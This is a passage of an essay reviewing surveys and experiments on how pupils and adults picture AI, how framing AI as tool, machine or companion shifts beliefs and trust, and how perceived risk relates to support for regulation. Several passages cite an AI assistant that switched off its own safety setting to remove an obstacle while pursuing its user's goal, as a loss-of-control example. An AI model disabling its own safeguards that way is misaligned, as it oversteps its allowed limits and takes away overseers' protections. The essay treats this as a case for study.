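Surveys suggest that pupils who know more about AI worry about different things than pupils who know less. In *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception* (2025), Finnish upper secondary pupils were most concerned about inaccurate or biased AI, the loss of critical thinking and creativity, and cheating. Pupils who rated their own AI competence highly emphasized the systems and institutions more, while those who rated it lower worried more about themselves and their learning. None of the main worries was about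 an AI system acting against its instructions.

Despite the study's title, a correlation can't show that competence shapes the worries. A pupil who struggles at school may both feel less competent with AI and worry more about her learning. The pupils also rated their own competence, and Chinese teenagers tended to rate theirs too highly.

Pupils' general attitudes to AI aren't a reliable guide to how much they worry about it either. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (Sivenas, 2025) found that attitudes to AI and anxiety about it were essentially uncorrelated among pupils who used the chatbot in class. The pupils were moderately anxious about learning to use AI and more concerned about it replacing people's jobs. A lesson that makes pupils enthusiastic about AI may therefore leave their fears unchanged.

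The Australian study comes closest to a direct test. Bergh and colleagues surveyed pupils in years 7 to 10 before and after a one-day workshop by Day of AI Australia, a charity. All the pupils had lessons on how AI works and on its ethics. Depending on the school's timetable, they then had either lessons on safety, privacy and misinformation or a lesson on careers. The 163 pupils who answered afterwards rated their knowledge of AI clearly higher than the 205 who answered before, with an effect size (*r*) of 0.445, where 0.1 is usually considered small and 0.5 large.

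Pupils' worries about AI hardly changed. Their agreement with a statement about worrying that AI would affect their job changed by a barely detectable amount (*r* = 0.106, *p* = 0.049), and the paper doesn't report whether it rose or fell. There was no significant change in their view of whether AI's effect on society will be positive (*p* = 0.09) or in their worry that a teacher would suspect them of using AI. The researchers ran 15 such comparisons, and at the conventional threshold each had a one in twenty chance of looking significant by accident, so I wouldn't put any weight on the result about jobs.

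The workshop shows that teaching can make pupils much more confident in their knowledge without changing their broad worries much, at least on the day. It can't show whether pupils who start to see AI as an agent become more afraid of losing control of it, because it didn't teach one picture of AI in place of another and the survey covered worries about jobs, school and society in general.

No published school study appears to have asked pupils before and after lessons which AI risks they think are most serious, or what they want government to do about them. Schools therefore provide almost no direct evidence on two of the four links from curriculum to policy, and the experiments that test those links use adults.

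### Six small studies of new lessons

The studies of lessons have similar weaknesses, and most of these come from how hard it is to do research in schools.

| Study | Learners | Comparison group | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and Tedre | 162 university students | None | End of a one-week activity |
| Van Brummelen and colleagues, Alexa week | 47 pupils | None | Fifth day |
| Van Brummelen and colleagues, family workshops | 49 children and parents | None | Second day |
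| Ozturk and colleagues | 39 pupils who answered surveys | None | End of the course |
| Clerc and colleagues | 116 pupils | 40 pupils from other classes | Two days later |
| Bergh and colleagues | 205 before, 163 after | None | Same day |

Small studies can easily miss a real change. A study of 47 pupils found no significant drop in how human-like they thought Alexa was, but the true effect might still be a modest drop. The family workshops were also small, and the researchers divided the 49 participants by country, generation, language and experience. With so many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance.

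Only the French study had a comparison group, and it assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random. The two groups answered the questionnaire similarly beforehand, but one could still have been better at science.

Most of the tests also closely match the lesson. Students who have spent a week choosing training data will naturally mention it when asked why models make mistakes. The Australian pupils rated their own understanding of AI training and bias a few hours after lessons on those subjects, and no one checked whether their ratings were accurate. Clerc and colleagues did better by setting science problems that the workshop had not covered. Nobody gave pupils a new situation, such as an AI system that meets a locked setting, and asked what the system would do next.

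Some of the learners were unusually keen. Teachers picked five or six pupils each for the Alexa week, and families signed up for the later workshops themselves. Ozturk and colleagues recruited from a summer camp and an online programme. The Finnish and French studies used ordinary classes, so they are better evidence of what would happen in a normal school or university course. In every study, though, some of the people testing the lesson had developed it or belonged to the organisation behind it, and they may have hoped it would work.

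Some pupils also drop out between the lesson and the test. In France, 27 pupils who attended the workshop were absent two days later. In Australia, 35 pupils from one school never returned the second survey, and because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers couldn't compare each pupil's answers before and after. If the pupils who left had lost interest, the average score would have risen without anyone learning anything.

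## What do adults think AI is?

Most adults left school before AI was on any curriculum, so they learned what it is from films, the news and, more recently, using it. They can already vote, so their mental models may affect policy long before those of today's pupils do. Researchers mostly measure these mental models by asking factual questions with a fixed list of answers, or by asking people what AI is like.

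In older surveys, many adults associated AI with robots. *'Scary Robots'* (2019) describes a nationally representative UK survey in which 42 percent of people gave a plausible definition of AI and 25 percent thought it meant robots. The survey also presented eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four gloomy. Stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. A fear close to loss of control was therefore familiar before ChatGPT existed, though many people may have pictured the AI as a humanoid robot.

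Robots are less prominent in recent American answers. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. In Pew's chart of the answers, 29 percent named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or science fiction. The drop from 25 to 8 percent doesn't measure a change in belief, because the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT first may also still expect future AI to resemble the Terminator.

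### A database, a script or a guess

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. They published the data, and Punya Mishra, an education scholar at Arizona State University, analysed the factual questions in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Most people knew what chatbots are for, since 86 percent said that they write and answer questions with text. Far fewer could say what a chatbot is doing when it replies:

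- 45 percent said it looks up the exact answer in a database
- 28 percent said it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned, which Mishra counts as the correct answer
- 21 percent said it follows a script of prewritten responses
- 6 percent said a person in the background writes each answer

Regular users did no better, with 27 percent choosing the correct answer and 44 percent choosing the database. This isn't very surprising, because a reply looks the same whether a program found it or composed it. People who never used chatbots were slightly more likely to know that AI can make things up (52 percent, against 49 percent of users), but the gap is too small to mean much.

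The four shares in the Searchlight survey add up to 100 percent, so people who didn't know had to pick an answer anyway. *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023) quotes one such person, who was asked where a chat tool's answers came from and replied, "I have no idea." If everyone who guessed in the Searchlight survey had chosen at random among the four answers, the 6 percent who chose the hidden human writer would mean that at most about 24 percent were guessing, and that at least 39 percent really believed in the database. But people who guess tend to avoid the least plausible answer, so the share who really believed in the database could be lower.

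The "correct" answer is also incomplete. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, agrees that a language model isn't a lookup table, since most replies recombine patterns from many sources. But Lin also counts "just next-token prediction" as a misconception, because it describes the model and leaves out the product built around it. GeneGPT, for example, let a language model query public genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who says that a chatbot looks up an exact answer is now partly right, because many chatbots do look things up, but is still wrong about the exact answer, because the model writes the reply.

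### Errors that the three frames miss

Someone who thinks AI looks up answers in a database can call it a tool, and so can someone who thinks it follows a script. The tool, mirror and agent frames describe what kind of thing AI is, but these errors are about how it works, so they don't belong to any one frame. In Dennett's terms, both people take the design stance but have the wrong design in mind. A survey that asked only whether AI is a tool would group them with someone who understands language models well, although the three would expect different things to go wrong.

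To someone who thinks AI is a database, its answers seem to deserve the trust people give a reference book, because somebody entered the facts and perhaps checked them. If an answer is wrong, the obvious explanation is an outdated entry or tampering. This person might worry about who controls the entries and whether their own details are among them. They would not expect the system to invent legal cases, as a chatbot did in the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*.

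There is some evidence that people do transfer trust in this way. The young Indians and Americans in *New contexts, old heuristics* (2024) often treated generative AI as a better search engine. They assumed that search engines rank results by quality, and trusted the chatbot's single answer as they would a top result. One 22-year-old described ChatGPT as "pulling from this archive of information". The study doesn't show how often this error leads people to trust chatbots. Mishra suspects that the database idea is behind many problems with AI misinformation, but he doesn't report whether the people who chose it trusted chatbots more than others.

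If a chatbot follows a script, somebody at the company wrote every reply, and trusting the chatbot means trusting the company. Dangerous advice then looks like malice or carelessness, and the company can fix it by deleting a line. In this view, the furniture company's assistant could not have switched off its safety setting unless someone had written that step in advance. To someone who believes this, loss of control would seem nearly impossible. The 33 percent in the Searchlight survey who thought programmers write rules for how AI should write might well reach the same conclusion.

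A database doesn't do anything until someone consults it, so that error should also make loss of control seem far-fetched. This inference may be wrong, because people don't always draw the conclusions their beliefs imply. The Searchlight survey also asked about dangers and regulation, so anyone could use its public data to check whether the two groups' worries differ.

### Twenty ways to finish a sentence

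The largest study using the second method is *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through the online panel Prolific, in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. Participants gave "the best metaphor for how AI works" by completing a sentence of the form "AI is like … because …". The researchers told them that accuracy didn't matter. After removing answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups into 20 dominant metaphors.

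The most common comparisons were to a tool such as a calculator (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent) and a robot (8 percent). Mirrors made up 4 percent, and thieves were the rarest at 0.5 percent. No category matches the agent frame. The assistant comes close, as do a few of the animals, such as "a tame wolf" that could be dangerous. But the question was how AI works, so people who worry about what it might do had little reason to say so.

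To score human-likeness, Cheng and colleagues had a language model estimate which pronoun would fit in place of "AI" in each metaphor:

*A* = log [(*P*(he) + *P*(she)) / *P*(it)]

"He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher", so *A* is above zero and the metaphor counts as human-like. For "hammer", *A* is below zero.

To score metaphors for warmth and competence, the researchers used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They ran it on the metaphors and on words that earlier research had tied to warmth or coldness. Subtracting the average list for the cold words from the average list for the warm words gives a direction from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth score is the cosine of the angle between its list and that direction, which can range from −1 to 1. They scored competence the same way, with a different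 set of words.

The scores are rough for any one person. "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" both scored as warm, while a comparison with a friend who can't get up and leave scored as cold. Errors like these partly cancel out in an average of a thousand answers, so the monthly trends are more reliable.

Over the study period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent and average warmth by 41 percent, while average competence fell by 8 percent, all relative to their starting levels. People increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer, a search engine or a mirror. Computers and search engines are among the metaphors that score highest on competence, so a switch from computers to friends would lower average competence even if nobody had changed their opinion of what AI can do.

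Groups of Americans also differed, and human-likeness did not go with trust in any simple way.

| Group | Human-likeness | Competence | Trust in AI | Metaphors more common in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and non-binary people, compared with men | Higher | Lower | Lower | Robot, genie |
| Non-white people, compared with white people | Higher | Higher | Higher | Genie, god |
| People over 37, compared with younger adults | Higher | Lower | Higher | Friend |

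Women and non-binary people used more human-like metaphors for AI than men did, but trusted it less. Their metaphors were also colder, and warmth predicted trust better than human-likeness did. Seeing AI as a person therefore doesn't necessarily lead people to trust it, because they can compare it to a person they don't like.

### How much a metaphor predicts

Cheng and colleagues report an *r*², the share of the differences between people that a statistical model accounts for, of 0.21 for trust in AI and 0.18 for willingness to adopt it. About four fifths of the differences in trust therefore remain unexplained. The metaphors account for only part of the 0.21, since age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often a person used AI accounted for 0.12 on their own. Adding the 20 dominant metaphors raised the figure by 0.03, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised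 it by another 0.06. For adoption, the starting figure was 0.10, and the two additions raised it by 0.02 and 0.05.

So knowing a person's metaphor for AI improves predictions of trust based on age and habits, but not by much. Because the researchers surveyed each person only once, they can't tell whether warm metaphors lead to trust or trust leads people to choose warm metaphors. Everyone also gave a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, and having just called AI a thief could make a person report less trust. Cheng and colleagues didn't ask which harms people feared, so their results are only indirect evidence of how beliefs about AI affect perceived risk.

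How often a person uses AI was the strongest predictor in the American data, and it is a strong predictor in Britain too. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Compared with other people, weekly users had three to five times the odds of trusting information from chatbots, depending on the topic, and about a third of the odds of being worried about the risks. Using chatbots may make people trust them more, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more. The share of participants who had used a chatbot was also unusually high, at 93 percent, compared with 58 percent in a 2026 Ipsos study that Enock and Margetts cite.

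### What one answer can show

The two methods give very different impressions of how many people think AI looks things up. In the Searchlight survey, 45 percent chose the database, while only 14 percent of Cheng and colleagues' participants compared AI to a search engine or a library. The surveys were a year or more apart, but the methods probably explain much of the gap. A fixed list can suggest an idea people had never considered. A metaphor conveys only one or two features, so people who say "assistant" may well think that AI looks things up. One participant called AI "a very smart scientific calculator with access to the internet", which the researchers classified as a tool.

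A fixed list can mislead even more when the questions are about minds. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a chatbot for about four minutes and then rate it on a list of qualities. This is a common way to measure mind attribution, the extent to which a person believes a system has mental capacities. On a five-point scale, 75 percent rated the chatbot as conscious. But when the researchers asked the same people what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. They wrote about how well the conversation flowed (32 percent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 percent) and how fast it replied (23 percent).

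A person can believe that a chatbot is conscious and still mention its speed first, so the answers to the open question don't prove that the ratings were meaningless. But it is hard to believe that a short chat convinced three quarters of people that the chatbot was conscious and that they then didn't mention it. The participants were answering in eight languages, and many of them may have taken "conscious" to mean something like "alert" or "attentive".

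Other surveys give much lower figures. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found that about half of 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans, strongly rejected the idea that AI can be conscious. They recruited people through mailing lists and social media, and 30 percent worked in technology, so this is no better as an estimate for the whole population. In Enock and Margetts' survey, 45 percent of weekly users said that chatbots felt slightly human-like, 36 percent moderately and 5 percent completely. *The Netherlands trusts AI*, the company Conclusion's own undated survey of 1,000 Dutch people, found that 25 percent believed AI weighs arguments in the same way as a human. Each question uses a different word for human-likeness, and the answers seem to depend heavily on the word used.

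How human-like people find a chatbot also varies by country. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' chatbot 3.98 out of 5 on average for being human-like, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Trends in American metaphors may therefore be a poor guide to what people elsewhere believe.

Asking adults to make predictions would probably reveal more, as it would with pupils. A researcher could ask whether two people who type the same question into a chatbot will get the same reply, word for word. Someone who really believes the chatbot answers from a database or a script should say yes, while someone who thinks it composes its answers has no reason to.

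## Does describing AI as a machine, a tool or a companion change what people believe?

Surveys can't settle whether people trust AI because they see it as a friend or the other way round, but experiments that randomly assign people to hear different descriptions can. Chen and colleagues ran two such experiments with short videos, probably the closest tests so far of what happens when a teacher calls AI a tool.

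### Three videos about one technology

In November 2024 Chen and colleagues recruited 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI. Each person watched one of three videos about large language models, or no video. The videos all lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, much the same opening and a similar passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text. One part was different in each:

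- The machine video explained how a model writes. It weighs clues in the text so far, gives every word it knows a probability, picks one of the likeliest, and repeats.
- The tool video listed things people use models for, such as summarising documents and practising for interviews, and gave tips on wording a request.
- The companion video compared using a model to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you" and called models "social and intelligent beings".

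Everyone then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three groups based on which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
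| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised viewers' ratings of AI's capacity to think and feel by about half a point, but did not raise their ratings of its bodily capacities. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers inferred more than the narrator told them. Part of the effect may come from the pictures, since the companion video showed the model as a robot and the other two showed it as a box.

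The machine and tool videos did not lower these ratings below those of people who saw no video. The physiological and emotional ratings may have had little room to fall, since they averaged 1.12 and 1.75 across all four groups on a scale that starts at 1. But the cognitive ratings averaged 4.60, and the two videos didn't lower those either. Perhaps most people already thought of a chatbot as a machine or a tool, so the videos only confirmed that view.

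Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings (4.95, against 4.47 for those who saw none), but the average ratings hardly differed (2.51 against 2.44). The Australian school workshop also made pupils more confident in their knowledge but barely changed their worries. Extra confidence is useful only to pupils who already understood AI correctly.

### What a lesson about tools might do

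People who watched the tool video agreed more strongly that they trusted the results from language models than people who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). The other two groups were in between. Chen and colleagues don't report a reliable difference between people who watched the tool video and people who watched no video, so the tool video may have raised trust, the companion video may have lowered it, or both.

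The videos' closing sentences could also explain some of the gap, because each viewer heard one shortly before answering a question about trust. The tool video ends with advice to learn how to use models "to obtain reliable information", which implies that models can provide it. The companion video ends with the question of "when we can trust them".

The tool video had a clearer effect on viewers' confidence that they could get a model to do what they wanted, which was higher than with no video (5.39 against 4.70). The machine video had a similar effect (5.15), and its viewers also felt more positive about language models in general than people who saw no video.

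The AILit Framework uses the phrase "nonhuman tool" to discourage pupils from treating AI as a person. Chen and colleagues found no sign that calling AI a tool does this by itself, at least for adults. But the narrator of their video never said that AI isn't human, and the framework's exercise also has pupils find and rewrite misleading phrases. A lesson more like the video, with a list of uses and advice on prompts, would probably make pupils more confident users without changing their beliefs about AI minds. It might also make them trust AI more, which would be a problem for a school that wants pupils to check what a chatbot tells them.

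### Answers that contradict themselves

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment, with the same videos and 604 new participants, to test whether the descriptions also change how much people rely on a model's answers. This time participants rated only ten of the capacities and answered eight factual questions with the help of Theta, a fictional language model whose answers the researchers had prepared.

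People who watched the companion video again gave higher ratings, and there was no evidence that the effect on beliefs had changed in nine months. Ratings were slightly lower overall, mainly because those for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22. People may have become harder to impress as they got used to chatbots, but the researchers had also changed how they chose participants. In 2024 they excluded people who rated their own knowledge of AI as moderate or better, and in 2025 they excluded people who used chatbots more than twice a week.

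Each question had two possible answers, and Theta chose one and explained it in about 100 words. Half of its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one question was whether people can scuba dive at Port Royal, a Jamaican city that sank in an earthquake in 1692. In one version Theta answered yes, then said that the government had completely banned diving there, then recommended the licensed tours.

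The researchers measured reliance by how often a person's final answer matched Theta's. Overall, the videos made no detectable difference, with matches between 74 and 77 percent in every group. People in all groups relied on Theta less when it contradicted itself (62 percent, against 85 percent for consistent answers). The drop was larger among people who had watched the machine video, from 87 to 57 percent. Someone who has just learned that a model picks likely words one at a time may more easily believe that it could contradict itself within a paragraph. The tool video, which covered what models are used for but not how they work, did not enlarge the drop.

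This extra caution would not have helped people answer correctly, because Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones. Participants got about 45 percent of the questions right in both cases, which is worse than tossing a coin. The questions were obscure, and people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80 percent) than when it was right (71 percent). Outside the experiment, a contradiction is usually a good reason to check an answer, so this caution is still worth teaching.

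Some people rated the capacities before working with Theta, and others rated them after. Among people who had watched the tool video, those who had already used Theta gave lower cognitive ratings (4.79 against 5.33). The gap was similar among people who had watched the companion video (5.41 against 5.83). This fits the guess that pupils become more sceptical when a lesson shows them a system's limits, but the evidence is weak because there was no reliable difference across all the groups together.

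People who gave Theta higher cognitive ratings also relied on it more, while emotional ratings didn't predict reliance. This is only a correlation. If the link is causal, teaching pupils that a chatbot has no feelings would do little to stop them believing its answers, because their belief depends on how clever they think it is.

The participants in Chen and colleagues' 2024 experiment were far from typical, even of adults, because about 94 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. They rated language models straight after watching a single video, so the results don't show whether any effect would last a week. The researchers also didn't ask which harms people feared or what they wanted government to do.

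### Changing only the words

The Raspberry Pi Foundation's advice to teachers assumes that wording alone matters. The videos can't show whether it does, because they gave people different facts as well as different names for AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording on American adults in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took news articles, press releases and white papers about language models or recommendation systems and wrote two versions of each passage with the same content. For example, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in one version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the other.

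In total, 718 people each read seven or eight pages of one version. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. For the texts about language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

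To check that reading could change people's minds, the researchers gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for the change. They also became less confident in safety testing, but that result is harder to interpret because the questions about testing were different before and after reading. Everyone got them in the same order, so the later questions may have drawn lower answers whatever people had read.

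Even the articles about catastrophe produced no clear change in beliefs about loss of control. The questions on that subject differed before and after reading, so the questionnaire may not have been able to detect a modest change in the belief that matters most to the agent frame. Hou and colleagues also point out that small effects could add up when people meet the same language repeatedly, as pupils do over years of lessons.

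An earlier experiment also found that human-like wording had little effect on trust. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented 16 AI products and wrote two short descriptions of each, one human-like and one neutral. They showed 954 people pairs of similar products, one described each way, and asked which product they would trust more. When people chose for their own use, they picked the product with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51 percent, which is not reliably different from half.

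The product mattered more than the wording. People leaned towards the recommendation systems and personal assistants that were described in human-like terms. But they leaned the same way when the researchers repeated the study with a different kind of human-like language, such as words about acting instead of words about thinking. Many people also wrote that they had picked the lesser of two evils, because they would sooner trust an app with their hobbies than one with their money. Making people choose between two products is therefore an imprecise way to measure the effect of wording.

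### "Artificial intelligence" or "computer program"

The name for the whole system may matter more than the verbs around it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, asked 397 people, most of them British, to rate one of ten terms. "Artificial intelligence" received the most human-like ratings. The researchers then asked 622 other people about a worker called Chris. In one story, a system evaluates Chris's calls with customers, and in the other, it tells him which machine part to check. In both, the system decides without human intervention, and only its name varied within each story.

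| Term | Human-likeness (1 to 5) | Trust in evaluating Chris (1 to 7) | Trust in assigning his work (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| A human manager | not rated | 4.61 | 5.38 |

These results give modest support to the Foundation's advice to say "application" or "model" instead of "an AI", since plainer names made the system seem less like a person. The names had no simple effect on trust. People trusted a "statistical model" more than any other system to judge Chris's performance, but less than any other to assign his work. Only 40 to 48 people read each version, so the smaller differences may be noise. The names made no difference when people judged whether such systems would do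 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing illness, better than a human.

Langer and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT existed, when people probably associated "artificial intelligence" with fewer everyday products. The ten terms they studied did not include "agent".

### An agent that isn't a friend

None of this tests the agent frame properly. Chen and colleagues' companion video suggests feelings as well as goals, so we can't tell which changed people's ratings. People may not separate goals from feelings anyway. In the study's data, "having intentions" was grouped with the emotional capacities, not with reasoning or remembering. People who credited a model with intentions also tended to credit it with feelings, which is the confusion that a teacher using the agent frame has to avoid.

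Theta also only answered questions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most research on trust in AI concerns systems that recommend or inform. When a system sends an email or changes a file, its user also has to judge whether it should have acted at all.

The best evidence on describing a system as acting on its own comes from *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025), which reports four experiments with 2,702 American adults in total about an invented assistant called Corion. In the experiment on autonomy alone, half of the 254 participants read that Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts independently. They read, for example, that it had recently stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. The others read that Corion can do none of this.

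People who read about an autonomous Corion rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100, compared with 12 in the other group. They also agreed more that AI in general may harm people, though the difference was small (0.28 standard deviations). Their support for bans on advanced AI did not change reliably.

The two largest experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, varied whether Corion was autonomous and whether it could feel. Describing it as autonomous again raised perceived harm and again had no effect on support for bans. In the largest experiment, though, that description accounted for only about 0.3 percent of the variation in perceived harm. Reading that Corion could feel increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in another and made no difference in the last.

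Teachers may be able to explain an AI system's goals without suggesting that it has feelings. When people read only that Corion was autonomous, they rated it much higher for feeling pain and other kinds of sentience, a difference of 1.3 standard deviations. When they also read whether it could feel, autonomy had only a small effect on those ratings. A teacher who says that an AI system pursues a goal should probably add immediately that this doesn't mean it has feelings.

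Corion is still far from a non-human agent, because every participant read that it had a boss, was blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime while its colleagues went home. Its autonomy was also extreme, since it chose new goals out of curiosity. The furniture company's assistant kept the goal its user had given it and removed an obstacle. That kind of independence is less dramatic and more useful to teach.

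The questions about bans also fit that kind of system poorly. One asked about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and another about a ban on developing sentience in AI. Someone who worries that an assistant will switch off its own safety setting has little reason to support either, and Pauketat and colleagues' policy questions didn't cover limits on what such a system can do.

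## Do people who picture AI differently want different safeguards?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and many think politicians should do more about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a national survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in which fewer than two in ten adults expected AI to affect the country positively over the next decade, and more than twice as many expected it to do harm. Many people use AI despite distrusting it. According to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024.

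It is harder to find out which danger people would deal with first, because the answer depends on the list they are given. In the Searchlight survey of August 2025, which also asked how chatbots work, 42 percent chose job losses, 35 percent privacy, 33 percent misinformation, 32 percent loss of human control and 12 percent human extinction. When Travis M. asked about 16 worries in *What's scaring people about AI?*, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came out well ahead of the rest. All three are things people do with AI, but people who worry about them don't necessarily think of AI as a tool. Someone who thinks of AI as an agent can still worry more about scams, because scams are already happening.

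People are also much more likely to agree that a danger is real than to put it first. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48 percent of American adults agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, four times the share who picked extinction from the Searchlight list two years later. Opinion may have shifted in between, but the question format probably explains more of the gap.

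CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes a survey in which majorities of both parties supported all five proposals for regulating AI and a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents didn't have to choose which proposal they would keep if Congress passed only one. People are less willing to accept trade-offs, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), which describes a survey by the non-profit Fathom. In that survey, 35 percent of Americans were both excited and concerned about AI.

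### Fear and regulation

The link from perceived risk to support for regulation has the most evidence. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers that 1,099 American adults gave between May and July 2023. They measured perceived risk by averaging people's agreement with four statements, which said that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm them, people in the USA, and future generations. They also measured support for softer policies, which would slow AI down through public campaigns and regulation, and for stronger ones, which would ban AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI.

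Among people with similar backgrounds, politics and levels of trust, each additional standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) of perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing down and 0.59 more for bans. Background and politics alone explained 6 to 8 percent of the differences in what people wanted. Adding trust raised this to 20 to 28 percent, and adding perceived risk as well raised it to 46 percent.

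This link is strong partly because the questions are similar. Someone who agrees that AI is likely to cause human extinction has a fairly obvious reason to support a ban on AI smarter than humans. Everyone also answered both sets of questions in one survey, and Bullock and colleagues say they could not test what causes what.

The study did not measure how people picture AI, and its risk score does not distinguish between harms. "Harmful to me personally" could mean a lost job, a faked video or an assistant that disables its own safety setting. People with different worries can have the same score, so the study can't show whether different worries lead people to want different rules.

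One question does come close to the agent frame, asking whether people trust the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. Someone who thinks of AI as an agent might well say no. But the researchers averaged the answer with two others, about trust in companies and whether they put safety before profit, so the score mixes beliefs about the technology with opinions of the industry.

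### Choosing between two proposals

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. For each pair, they picked one proposal and rated both.

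Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, so safety proposals were no more likely than others to come from a government, for example. If people chose safety proposals more often, safety itself must have been the reason.

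People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent. This 12-percentage-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for who writes the rules and where they apply. The countries agreed more about safety than about the other features of the proposals.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
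|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No reliable difference | Governments | National |

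The safeguards people wanted also depended on the kind of AI. People had no clear preference between governments and firms as regulators of AI at work, but preferred governments for AI in policing and warfare. Their preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare.

The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk, expected it to affect them badly, or found its consequences unpredictable. People who saw AI as a high risk and people who knew more about it were also more likely to say that AI needs regulation at all. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals but not people's views or knowledge of AI, so these comparisons are correlations.

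"Knowledge" here means recognising face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes as something people fear from AI. About 23 percent of respondents got all three questions right. They preferred governments to firms more strongly than others did, but preferred safety over innovation about as strongly. Someone could easily pass this test and still believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, so the test is a better measure of whether people follow the news than of how they think AI works.

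The question about unpredictability comes closer, since people use mental models to predict things. But it was about AI's consequences for society, not how a system behaves. Someone could think chatbots always follow instructions and still be unable to predict how they will affect the job market.

The proposals also don't separate the safeguards that matter here. Training users, auditing data and limiting what an AI system may do are all ways to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms". After the furniture company's accident, people who blame the operator, the data or the assistant's pursuit of its goal could all choose the same proposal.

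### What people mean by "uncontrollable"

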